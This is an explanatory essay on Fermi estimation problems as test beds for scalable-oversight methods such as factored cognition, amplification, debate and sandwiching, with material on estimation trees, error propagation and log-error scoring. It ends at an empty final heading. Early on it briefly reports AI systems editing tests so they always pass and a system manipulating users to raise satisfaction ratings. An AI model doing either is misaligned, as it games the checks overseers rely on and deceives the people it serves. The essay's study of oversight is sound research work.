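# Fermi estimation problems as tests of oversight by decomposition

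## What Fermi problems are and why oversight researchers want known answers

A Fermi problem is a question whose numerical answer people estimate from other quantities, instead of measuring it or calculating it exactly. The standard example is estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Physics teachers have set such questions for decades. Some AI safety researchers are interested in them because they want to know whether people can supervise an AI system on very hard work by splitting that work into small questions. To find out, they need practice tasks that split into parts and have answers they can check.

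### Work that no one person can check

Training an AI system requires a way to tell good output from bad. In Go, the rules provide one. For sorting photographs, a person can look and judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes harder tasks as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier, and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the material to judge whether someone else has done them well. One could judge an economic policy by looking at growth several years later, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that.

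The usual stopgap is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want. Proxies become unreliable when a system optimises hard for them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that pursues high user satisfaction ratings and may end up manipulating the users. Similarly, programmers check code by running tests, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that AI systems in even slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests so that they always pass.

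Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though they define it in slightly different ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces one definition to a 2016 paper about making good use of a limited amount of human supervision. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used the term to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of time and the second a shortage of skill, and an overseer may well face both. The proposed methods are still at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits* notes no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

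Some remedies rely on the idea that a person who cannot check a whole task may still be able to handle part of it. Factored cognition means solving a hard task by splitting it into small questions, each answered by someone who sees little of the rest. The non-profit Ought described how this could work in a 2018 talk. A person opens a workspace that contains one question. She can answer it, make notes on a scratchpad or ask sub-questions, each of which opens a new workspace for someone else. Nobody spends more than, say, 15 minutes on a workspace, and each person sees only their own question and the answers to their sub-questions. Someone working within these limits is a bounded worker, and a language model with limited context can take the same role. The hope is that a bad result could then arise only through a series of small steps that people had each endorsed. Ought called this "far from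 a guarantee" but a better starting point than a system whose reasoning nobody sees.

Iterated amplification turns the same idea into a training method. A person splits a hard question into useful sub-questions, sends them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer in one step. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the next round of combined answers is slightly better too. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the useful work. Nobody supplies the correct answer to the hard question, so the training signal comes entirely from how the person splits questions and combines answers.

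Debate, the subject of *AI safety via debate* (2018), also involves splitting questions. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the debaters as reducing a difficult question, step by step, to disagreements that a judge with limited resources can settle. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference from amplification is that each sub-question is answered by a debater already committed to an answer to the main question, rather than by an independent copy of the model.

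### Why the trials begin with known answers

All these methods are meant for cases where nobody can check the result, so they are hard to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this difficulty to how such tasks are defined. People struggle to evaluate any task that needs scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that an oversight method worked on it. Suppose forty bounded workers produce a plan for a city's transit system. If the plan looks odd, it may be bad, or it may be good in a way the experimenter does not understand. The experimenter does not learn much more from a plan that looks sensible.

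Researchers can get around this by testing the method on people who do not know the answer, while the experimenter does. Bowman and colleagues build on a proposal by Cotra (2021) called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text.

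For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had an answer key. Some were specialised exam questions. The others were about short stories of some 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes and a chatbot. People working with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The experiment had only five people on each task, and the analysis left out one person from each group who had outscored the model without help. The time limit is worth borrowing because it turns an ordinary reading exercise into something the participant cannot fully check, while the experimenter still has the answers.

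Debate researchers have also used questions with known answers, because they can't measure a judge's accuracy without knowing which side was right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes early trials at OpenAI with simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many of them from a book of puzzles, and later trials by other groups with reading-comprehension questions. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but some other results were better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several experiments in which judges did worse with a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two models on opposing sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, some supervised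 by people (507 in total) and others by weaker language models. Debate helped the people correct their judgments, but not the weaker models.

Iterated amplification was also first tested on problems with known answers. Christiano and colleagues chose five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. Because a computer can work out the correct answers to these tasks, the researchers could compare amplification with ordinary training on correct answers, and amplification learned almost as quickly. But a hand-written program split the tasks into smaller parts, so the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real tasks, as the researchers acknowledged.

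In late 2018, Ought instead had people do the splitting, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, and since sessions lasted an hour, the group finished only a few of the problems it attempted. A more convenient task would have a known answer, leave the splitting to a person or a model, and be short enough to finish in one sitting, and Fermi problems seem to meet all three conditions.

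### The piano tuners of Chicago

Fermi problems are named after Enrico Fermi, the Italian American physicist who played a central part in inventing the atomic bomb. At the first test of the bomb, in 1945, he dropped pieces of paper as the blast passed and estimated its strength from how far they travelled. According to Plus Magazine, he was off by a factor of two; instruments measured the blast as equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. He also liked to give such problems to his students at the University of Chicago. In one example, from the University of Houston's *Back of an Envelope*, he asked them to estimate the number of piano tuners in town using only what they already knew.

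NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*, a page of teaching material, gives the reasoning as follows:

- Chicago has about 3,000,000 people. At four to a family, that makes 750,000 families.
- If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos.
- A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, 50 weeks a year, services 4 × 5 × 50 = 1,000 pianos a year.
- 150,000 ÷ 1,000 = 150 tuners.

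The last step assumes that every piano gets exactly one tuning a year. NASA's list of assumptions leaves that out, and it is easy to miss. If owners had their pianos tuned every two years, the answer would be 75.

A worked example in Outlook Business reaches a different number. It assumes 2.5 million people and two pianos for every hundred of them, which makes 50,000 pianos. At one tuning a year and two hours a tuning, that is 100,000 hours of work. A tuner works 1,600 hours a year, not counting travel, so the city needs 62.5 tuners. The written-out steps show where the two estimates differ. NASA's estimate has three times as many pianos, and its tuner services 1,000 a year rather than 800. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the number of pianos, so anyone who wanted to settle it would know to look that up.

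How close these estimates are to the truth depends on what one counts. Outlook Business cites the psychologist Daniel Levitin, who found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, many of them duplicates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* puts the number of musical instrument repairers and tuners in metropolitan Chicago at 350. The Bureau's figures were 290 for May 2022 and 360 for May 2021. These survey estimates overcount the city's piano tuners by including people who repair violins and trumpets and by covering suburbs well beyond the city, but they also leave out the self-employed.

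| Estimate | Against 83 listings | Against 350 employees |
|---|---|---|
| NASA: 150 | 1.8 times too high | 2.3 times too low |
| Outlook Business: 62.5 | 1.3 times too low | 5.6 times too low |
| Plus Magazine: about 34 | 2.5 times too low | 10.4 times too low |

Most of these estimates are respectable for a few minutes' guesswork. Five of the six comparisons are within an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. But the estimates' ranking depends on the figure they are compared with. Outlook Business is closest to the listings, while NASA is closest to the official figure.

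### The case for Fermi problems

The argument for using Fermi problems in this kind of research, as Ought and researchers at Oxford did in a 2018 experiment, has five premises.

1. Fermi problems split into parts that different people can answer separately. Someone who estimates the share of families with a piano does not need to know that the main question is about tuners. Ought's 2018 talk used a Fermi estimate as one of its examples of decomposition, with upper and lower bounds for each component quantity.

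2. The experimenter knows the answer. This is less simple than it sounds. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How much coffee was consumed during EMNLP 2019?*, define Fermi problems as questions that people can only answer approximately, because exact computation is impractical or impossible. On a strict reading that leaves nothing to mark against. In practice experimenters use a reference answer, meaning whatever number they score the estimates against, and as with the tuners it may be an estimate itself.

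3. Log error gives a graded score. The log error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the reference answer, so an estimate ten times too high scores 1 and an estimate ten times too low scores −1. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong. An estimate can be a little less wrong than it was before the split, and the experimenter can see by how much.

4. The questions exist in quantity. Kalyan and colleagues published about 1,000 from quizzes and olympiads, a set they call REALFP, along with 10,000 synthetic ones. Each comes with a solution in the form of a small program and the facts it uses, so a researcher can inspect the intermediate steps as well as the final number.

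5. Results on Fermi problems are evidence about tasks that have no known answer. Without this premise the others show only that Fermi problems are convenient. It is also the hardest to support, since no answer key can confirm it. Sandwiching experiments need the same leap, and there is some reason to be careful with it: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

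There are two main objections to using Fermi problems to test decomposition. First, a good score may not come from decomposition, because people can look up the answers, as Conrad (2017) says of the piano tuner problem in *Physics Puzzler*, and a language model's training data may include them. Second, Fermi problems may be too easy to decompose, in which case success on them reveals little about tasks where most of the difficulty is finding the right sub-questions.

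## How an estimate splits into a tree and how errors pass through it

The piano tuner calculation is a small estimation tree, which consists of a main question, its sub-questions and the arithmetic that combines their answers. The main question, how many tuners the city has, splits into how many tunings the city needs each year and how many one tuner can do. These split again into sub-questions such as the number of families and the share of them with a piano. The sub-questions that aren't split further are the leaves, and their answers have to come from memory, a reference book or a guess.

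The sub-questions of a Fermi problem are often Fermi problems themselves. One example from Kalyan and colleagues asks how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest. The answer requires the volume of Everest and the volume of a dump truck, and few people know either. To estimate the mountain's volume, one can treat it as a cone and split the question again, into the height and the width of the base. This process has no natural end, so people stop when they reach a number they would rather guess than split.

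### Solutions written as programs

The programs that Kalyan and colleagues published as solutions give each sub-question either an operation on other sub-questions (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) or a value, along with the fact that supports it. One program works out how many litres of water a school uses each week:

- Water per week = days in a week × water per day
- Days in a week = 7
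- Water per day = water per student per day × number of students
- Water per student per day = 18 litres
- Number of students = 516

That makes 18 × 516 = 9,288 litres a day, and 7 × 9,288 = 65,016 litres a week. A researcher who doubts the 18 litres can replace that number and rerun the program without changing anything else.

The answer of 65,016 litres looks more exact than it is. The annotators took their facts from the internet and their own experience, and Kalyan and colleagues warn that these facts are not always fully accurate. The program also doesn't specify whether 18 litres is a student's average over all seven days of the week, which would make 65,016 right, or the amount used on each school day. If it is the school-day amount and the school is open five days a week, the total is 46,440 litres. The answer could therefore be 1.4 times too high even if all three leaves are correct.

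### Several trees for one question

Kalyan and colleagues also give a second way to estimate how many trucks it would take to empty Everest. One can estimate the number for Mount Rainier, a volcano near Seattle, and multiply by the number of Rainiers that would fit into Everest. Which tree is better depends on what the person knows, since someone from Seattle may have a feel for the size of Rainier but not for that of Everest.

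Both trees are valid. Let E, R and T be the volumes of Everest, Rainier and a truck. The first tree calculates E/T. The second calculates (R/T) × (E/R), which also equals E/T because R cancels, but only if both sub-answers use the same value for R. If the worker estimating R/T assumes that Rainier has a volume of 200 cubic kilometres and the worker estimating E/R assumes 100, the combined answer will be twice the correct value, even if both know the exact volumes of Everest and the truck.

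The collection has only one program for each question, so when a language model writes its own, Kalyan and colleagues compare its final number with the reference answer and don't require the same steps. This gives credit to valid alternatives, but also to a bad tree that happens to produce a number close to the right one.

### What a worker at a leaf has to know

In factored cognition a different bounded worker may answer each leaf, so each sub-question has to include everything the worker needs. It has to specify the unit, because if the worker answers in US gallons and the next step treats the figure as litres, the result will be too low by a factor of 3.8. It also has to include definitions, such as whether water for the school kitchen counts, and any assumption in another branch that the answer has to match. For example, "How much water does a student use on a day when the school is open?"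 is a better sub-question than one about daily consumption, and it still reveals almost nothing about the rest of the tree.

Clashes are easy to miss because each answer can be sensible on its own. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021), a blog post, estimates the population of Chile by multiplying the number of regions by the average population of a region. One person doing both steps will use the same meaning of "region" in each. If two workers split the steps, one might count the country's 16 official regions while the other estimates the average population of something the size of a county, and the product would be far too low.

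A person working alone can also adjust one leaf to offset a possible error in another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008), a set of course notes, estimates American oil imports from the number of cars, the miles each car travels and its fuel consumption. The notes assume 300 million cars, one for every person in the country, and acknowledge that this may be a bit high. Partly to compensate, they lower the annual mileage from 15,000 to 10,000. A worker who saw only the question about mileage would have no reason to do that. In this case the adjustment made little difference to the accuracy of the estimate. The notes arrive at 3 billion barrels a year, the higher mileage would have given 4.5 billion, and the true figure for 2006 was 3.7 billion.

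### How errors combine

A log error of 1 in either direction is one order of magnitude (OOM), and a factor of 2 is 0.30 OOM. When a tree multiplies its leaves, their log errors add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Someone who guesses twice the true number of families and half the true share that own pianos will still get the right number of pianos.

In practice people don't know their errors, though they may know roughly how large such errors tend to be. Let s be the typical log error of a leaf. Strictly, this is the standard deviation, and the guesses are as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors of n leaves are independent, their squares add:

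total² = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If an estimate multiplies four factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the typical total error is √4 × 0.30 = 0.60 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4. If all four errors pointed the same way, the result would be off by a factor of 16.

Errors often do lean the same way. A person who grew up among musicians may overestimate both how many families own a piano and how often they have it tuned. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ (0 for no connection, 1 for errors that always move together), and every leaf has the same typical error, the formula becomes:

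total² = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If four factors have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the total error is 0.95 OOM, a factor of 9. Ten independent factors of the same quality would give the same total error. Giving the leaves to different people should reduce the correlation, unless they all share the same misconception. Copies of a single language model may well make the same mistake.

When the tree divides one quantity by another, their log errors subtract, so positively correlated errors partly cancel. If two quantities are each typically off by a factor of 2 and their log errors have a correlation of 0.5, their product is typically off by a factor of 3.3, but their ratio by only a factor of 2. The number of Rainiers that fit into Everest is a ratio of two volumes. Treating each mountain as a cone may misjudge both volumes badly, but if it misjudges them by the same factor, the ratio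 is unaffected.

Sums work differently because the largest term dominates. Suppose the true total is 1,000,000 + 10,000. Doubling the first term almost doubles the total, while a tenfold overestimate of the second raises it by only 9 per cent. But if someone overestimates the second term by a factor of 1,000, it becomes the larger term and the total is about 11 times too high. When the terms are about equal, a sum can be more accurate than its parts. Four equal terms with independent errors of 10 per cent give a total that is typically off by about 5 per cent. Subtraction is much riskier. The difference between 1,000 and 900 is 100, but a person who guesses 990 instead of 900 gets 10, so a 10 per cent error in one leaf makes the answer ten times too small.

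### Why a split guess can be better

Multiplying uncertain numbers only adds uncertainty, so splitting a question helps only if people know the leaves better than the main question. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) gives a philosophical account of how this works. It starts from a trade-off between how likely a guess is to be true and how much it rules out. For example, "between 10 and 10,000 piano tuners" is very likely to be true but not very informative, while "exactly 100" is informative but probably false. On this account, one guess is better than another if it improves on one of these qualities without losing any of the other.

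People can make such an improvement by narrowing the range of values they believe plausible. Linnemann and Azhar imagine someone who initially estimates that there are 10 to 10,000 piano tuners, then works through a tree and arrives at 100. Even if she allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, her range has narrowed to between 10 and 1,000.

They describe two ways a person can know a leaf better than the whole. One is to draw on general knowledge. A person needs to know very little about Chicago to guess that a household there has about four people. The other is to build up from something familiar. To estimate how many penguins would fit in a kitchen, one can ask how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box, and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen. Each new sub-question brings its own uncertainty, so a good estimator stops when another split would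 add more uncertainty than it removes.

Linnemann and Azhar also give a version of the error formula that allows for correlated guesses. They suggest, for example, that household size may depend on city size, though they think this connection is weak enough to ignore. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the errors are correlated. If the estimator looks up Chicago's population, that leaf adds almost no correlated error, however strongly city size and household size are related.

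Their account's main limitation is that it concerns the guesser's own confidence, and a range can narrow around the wrong number. Their formula measures how uncertainty in the leaves affects the answer when the tree is right, but it does not detect errors in the tree itself.

### Do the errors cancel out?

Errors in the pieces of a Fermi estimate partly cancel, which is a popular explanation for why such estimates succeed, but the total error still grows as factors are added, though more slowly than their number. A textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) considers ten independent factors, each known to within a factor of 2. If every error pointed the same way, the product would be off by a factor of about 1,000. The textbook calls this far too pessimistic, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. The formula for independent errors confirms this, giving a factor of about 9,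 which is still much worse than the factor of 2 for a single piece. The textbook accordingly describes extra subdivision as carrying a small penalty.

The 2008 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make a stronger claim, that "the more you subdivide, the better". They assume that the error in a direct guess is a third of the number's exponent, so a guess at 10¹² is off by 4 OOM. If the number is split into 16 equal factors, each is about 10^0.75 and the guess at it is off by only 0.25 OOM. The errors partly cancel, so the total error is √16 × 0.25 = 1 OOM. Cancellation produces this gain only because the 16 factors divide the original 4 OOM of error among them. In a real estimate, each leaf adds its own error instead of taking a share of a fixed total. The model also implies that nobody makes any error about a quantity whose true value is 1, yet guesses at small numbers differ too. NASA's estimate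 has each piano tuned once a year, while Linnemann and Azhar assume three times.

Their tree is a good example of cancellation, and of why it should worry an overseer. Both trees start from 750,000 families or households:

| | NASA | Linnemann and Azhar |
|---|---|---|
| Pianos | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Tunings per piano per year | 1 | 3 |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 1,000 | 450 |
| Tuners | 150 | 100 |

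The two trees' estimates of the number of pianos differ by a factor of 10, yet their final answers are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. At least one tree has a badly wrong leaf that a score based on the final answer would not reveal.

### Errors in the tree itself

A structural error comes from a wrong or missing factor or operation, rather than a wrong value for a correct factor. Kalyan and colleagues found a clear case in a language model they had trained. The model had to estimate the number of punctuation marks in a book, using the fact that a book has about 5,000 sentences. The annotator's program multiplied 5,000 by three marks per sentence to get 15,000. The model divided 5,000 by 0.005 and got a million, which is about 67 times the annotator's answer, or 1.8 orders of magnitude too high.

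Some structural errors are easy to catch. In another question, the earth and moon are at opposite ends of a school playing field, and the task is to work out how far away the sun would be. The model multiplied one distance by another, which gives square kilometres, so a check of the units would have exposed the mistake. Checking the units helps less in the punctuation example, where the person checking has to think about what the numbers mean.

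Avoiding other errors requires knowledge of the subject. To estimate how far the sea would rise if all the world's ice melted, one has to know that only ice on land counts, because floating ice already displaces water. *Fermi Estimates*, an online guide, warns about quantities that don't scale. If one motorcycle can carry one person along a highway at 60 miles per hour, 30 motorcycles can carry 30 people at that speed, but 10,000 would cause a traffic jam. The guide recommends using a tree one is fairly confident in, even if it has more pieces or needs a wider range for each.

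More accurate answers at the leaves don't fix a structural error, and bounded workers can't easily notice one. For example, a worker estimating the number of sentences in a book can't see that someone else is about to divide by the wrong quantity. A second tree for the same question can help reveal the error if its designer didn't copy the first. But estimates from two sound trees, each with an independent typical error of 0.60 OOM, would still typically differ by a factor of 7, so only a large disagreement suggests a structural error.

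### When splitting wins

Sempere (2022), in *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, claims only that splitting a question "sometimes" gives a more accurate answer than estimating it directly. A direct estimate answers the main question without an explicit split. The decomposition gain is the fall in log error when a split estimate replaces a direct estimate made with the same resources. For example, an estimate from ten minutes of work on a tree should be compared with one from ten minutes of thought about the main question, not with the first number that comes to mind.

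Splitting wins if the tree's total error, including structural error, is smaller than the error of the direct estimate. When leaf errors and structural error are independent, the condition is:

leaf error² + structural error² < direct error²

The table applies this to four factors, each typically off by a factor of 2. Two of the rows have a structural error, also a factor of 2, which is about the error from assuming annual tunings in a city where people have their pianos tuned every two years.

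| Leaf errors | Structural error | Tree's total error | Direct estimate off by a factor of 10 (1.00 OOM) | Direct estimate off by a factor of 3 (0.48 OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 0.60 OOM | Gain of 0.40 | Loss of 0.12 |
| Independent | Factor of 2 | 0.67 OOM | Gain of 0.33 | Loss of 0.20 |
| Correlation 0.5 | None | 0.95 OOM | Gain of 0.05 | Loss of 0.47 |
| Correlation 0.5 | Factor of 2 | 1.00 OOM | No gain | Loss of 0.52 |

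If people's direct estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, splitting helps in most of these cases, though correlated errors remove nearly all of the gain. If direct estimates are off by only a factor of 3, splitting makes the estimate worse in every case. Even with a perfect tree, four independent leaves would each have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.7 to match that direct estimate.

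*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* proposes a way to check whether to split a question. The estimator writes down a number that seems too low and one that seems too high, for the main question and for each leaf. She then squares the width of each range on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The rule favours splitting if the leaves' squared widths add up to less than the main question's. For Chile's population, a range of 1 million to 100 million gives 4. The ranges for the number of regions (5 to 30) and people per region (500,000 to 5 million) give 0.6 and 1, a total of 1.6, so the rule favours splitting.

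This check relies on people knowing how uncertain they are, and in the published examples the direct ranges look too wide. One can turn each range into a direct estimate by taking its midpoint on the logarithmic scale:

| Quantity | Direct range | Its midpoint | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land area of the UK | 10,000 to 10 million km² | 1.3 times too high | 1.03 times too high |
| US oil imports | 1 million to 1 trillion barrels a year | 3.7 times too low | 1.2 times too low |
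| Population of Chile | 1 million to 100 million | 1.8 times too low | 1.1 times too high |

The first row comes from the 2014 MIT OpenCourseWare textbook, which splits the UK's area into a width and a height. Splitting improved all three estimates, but the direct estimates were already much more accurate than their ranges suggested. These are teaching examples, which people choose because they work. We need experiments to find out how large the errors in direct estimates usually are and whether splitting improves people's estimates.

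Those experiments need many questions, because the better method is often further off on a single question. In the most favourable row of the table, the tree is typically off by a factor of 4 and the direct estimate by a factor of 10. If the two errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the tree comes closer on only about 66 per cent of questions. Against direct estimates that are typically off by a factor of 3, the same tree is worse on average but still comes closer on about 43 per cent of questions.

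## Scoring an estimate by its logarithmic error

To compare split estimates with direct ones, an experimenter needs a rule for scoring each estimate. Percentage error works poorly for Fermi problems because anyone who knew the rule would guess low. An estimate ten times too high is off by 900 per cent, but one ten times too low is off by only 90 per cent.

The log error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the reference answer. It is 1 for an estimate ten times too high and −1 for an estimate ten times too low, so it treats the two mistakes as equally large. The absolute log error drops the sign and gives the distance between the estimate and the reference answer in orders of magnitude (OOM). The unit does not matter as long as both numbers use the same one.

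### Signed and absolute errors

The average signed error shows whether people tend to estimate too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025), in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, had ten students answer six questions twice. They first gave a gut feeling within 30 seconds, then had eight minutes with a search engine and a calculator. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

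| Log error | Gut feeling | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, signed | −1.03 | 0.14 |
| Mean, absolute | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| Root mean square | 1.89 | 2.25 |

Deliberation brought the mean signed error close to zero. The small change in the mean absolute error was not statistically significant. The root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, increased. The students no longer tended to underestimate, but their answers were now scattered widely on both sides of the true value.

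The students had been thinking aloud, so Salikutluk and Jäkel could find and correct misread questions and typing errors. After these corrections, the fall in absolute error was significant (p = 0.03), and the root mean square error also fell, from 1.73 to 1.59. With only 54 pairs of answers, whether deliberation appeared to reduce error depended on the measure and on a few corrections.

Psychologists used the absolute log error long before anyone tested language models on Fermi problems. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, call it the "order of magnitude error" and credit it to a 1996 paper by Norman Brown and Robert Siegler. Brown and Siegler's earlier paper, *Metrics and Mappings* (1993), proposed a general account of how people combine rules of thumb, knowledge of a subject and statistical intuition when they estimate.

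Kreis and colleagues asked German speakers for the populations of several dozen countries. The typical participant spent seven or eight seconds on each country and had a median error of about 0.35 OOM, a factor of 2.2. If such errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 0.52 OOM, or a factor of 3.3. A tree of four factors, each off by a factor of 2, would be less accurate than these direct estimates. The students' intuitive estimates of quantities such as the number of smartphone users in Dhaka were far less accurate, so splitting could improve them more.

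### The fp-score and its origin

Kalyan and colleagues convert the absolute log error into a score between 0 and 1, the fp-score:

fp-score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference answer)| ÷ 3)

| Estimate too high or too low by a factor of | fp-score |
|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 |

NASA's estimate of 150 piano tuners scores 0.91 against the 83 listings and 0.88 against the official figure of 350. Outlook Business's estimate of 62.5 scores 0.96 against the listings and 0.75 against the official figure.

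Kalyan and colleagues say they modelled the fp-score on Science Olympiad, an American competition for school teams. They describe its rule as deducting a third of the points for each order of magnitude of error, but the official rule is harsher. In Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2024), a team writes only the exponent of the power of ten closest to its answer, and earns 5 points if the exponent is right, 3 if it is off by one and 1 if it is off by two. These scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 of full marks, compared with 1, 0.67 and 0.33 under the fp-score. Abrams's *Fermi Questions*, a guide for teachers on the competition's website, gives the same points as the official rule.

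Scoring by whole exponents can also give a close estimate fewer points than a distant one. Science Olympiad rounds up from 5, so a correct answer of 5 × 10⁷ has the exponent 8. An estimate of 4.9 × 10⁷ is only 2 per cent too low, but its exponent is 7 and it loses two points. An estimate of 4.9 × 10⁸ is almost ten times too high and gets full marks. The fp-score gives these estimates 0.997 and 0.67 respectively. Rounding up from 5 is also a strange choice, since the midpoint between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2.

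Other competitions penalise errors differently. According to the physics teachers' group NJAAPT, the New Jersey Physics Olympics deducts one point out of ten for each power of ten of error, with a minimum of zero, so an answer 9 OOM off still earns something. In the University of Liverpool's *Fermi Quiz*, the mark is the difference between the exponents, and the lowest total wins. The penalty per OOM and the point where it stops are conventions, and estimation doesn't require a penalty of a third of a point or a limit of 3 OOM.

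### What each rule rewards

When a person is unsure of a quantity, the best single number to report depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a worker assigns a probability of 40 per cent to the quantity being 100, 25 per cent to 1,000 and 35 per cent to 1,000,000.

| Scoring rule | Best answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute log error | 1,000 | Median of the belief |
| Squared log error | About 4,500 | Geometric mean |
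| fp-score | 100 | Highest expected score, 0.57 |
| Squared error without logarithms | About 350,000 | Ordinary mean |

Under absolute log error, raising the answer slightly lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the worker's best answer is the median. Squaring the log error gives distant values more weight. The best answer is then the geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms converted back into an ordinary number.

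The fp-score has no such simple rule. Any error of 3 OOM or more scores zero, so the worker can ignore the value of 1,000,000 and concentrate on the two that lie close together. Answering 100 has the highest expected score even though it has a 35 per cent chance of scoring zero. An overseer worried about rare but enormous mistakes would not want to encourage this.

If a participant's belief is symmetrical and has a single peak on the logarithmic scale, all three logarithmic rules favour the same answer. If it is lopsided, the rules can favour different answers, so participants need to know which one applies. Salikutluk and Jäkel asked for an estimate as close as possible to the true value without specifying how errors of different sizes would be scored, so two students with the same belief could reasonably have given different answers.

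The rule also matters when different workers answer the leaves. Suppose a tree multiplies two independent leaves, and each worker thinks their leaf has a 60 per cent chance of being 1 and a 40 per cent chance of being 100. Both workers report their median, 1, so the tree gives 1. But the chance that both leaves are 1 is only 36 per cent, so the median of the product is 100. Geometric means don't have this problem. Each worker would report 6.3, and the tree would give 40, which is the geometric mean of the product. This is a good reason to ask bounded workers for geometric means in trees that only multiply and divide, even if the experimenter scores the final answer differently.

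### Very large errors

Errors on Fermi problems have heavy tails, meaning a few are enormous. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected answers to REALFP questions from 15 models. The median absolute error was 1.86 orders of magnitude (OOM), the mean was 3.65 and the largest was 142. In a set of 529 questions, a single error of 142 OOM would add 0.27 OOM to the mean.

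Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore count any error above 5 OOM as 5 before they average. The fp-score also caps each absolute log error, at 3 OOM. An average fp-score is 1 minus a third of the average capped error, so an average of 0.22 means an average capped error of 2.34 OOM.

Capping errors can reverse which of two methods scores better, for example when method A is off by 1 OOM on nine questions and by 20 OOM on the tenth, while method B is off by 2 OOM on all ten.

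| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute log error, no cap | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Mean absolute log error, capped at 5 OOM | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Median absolute log error | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean fp-score | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Method A is better on most questions, but someone who had to act on every answer might prefer method B. Capping the error hides this, along with any improvement above the cap, such as a fall from 20 orders of magnitude (OOM) to 6. The experimenter should choose the cap before seeing the results and report separately how often each method fails badly. Fortuna and Bertalanič report such failures by counting answers that are off by more than 2 OOM.

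Discarding strange answers is riskier than capping them. Kreis and colleagues left out any population estimate of 8 billion or more, which did little harm because there were few of them. But in an experiment on decomposition, a bad tree can easily produce an impossible number, and discarding such numbers would remove failures the experiment should count.

### Quantities that don't suit a logarithm

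Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Fortuna and Bertalanič started with 557 REALFP test questions and could use the 529 that had a positive, finite answer. If the reference answer is positive and someone estimates zero, the experimenter can give that estimate an fp-score of 0. But if a company's true profit was −2 million dollars, no positive estimate has a log error.

Logarithmic error is also meaningful only when zero on the scale means none of the quantity. Estimating 20°C when the true temperature is 10°C gives an error of 0.30 OOM, but in kelvins the same estimate is 293 against 283, and the error is 0.015 OOM. Calendar years have the same problem, so a guess of 1500 for an event in 2000 gets an fp-score of 0.96.

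Shares and percentages have an upper limit, which makes high scores easy to get. If the true share is 50 per cent, any guess between 5 and 100 per cent scores at least 0.67. Near the limit, a guess can also score well but be seriously wrong about the remainder. A guess of 95 per cent when the truth is 99 is off by only 0.02 OOM, but it puts the remainder at 5 per cent instead of 1, which is off by 0.70 OOM. If the tree uses the remainder, the experimenter should score that instead.

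### What a score of 0.22 is worth

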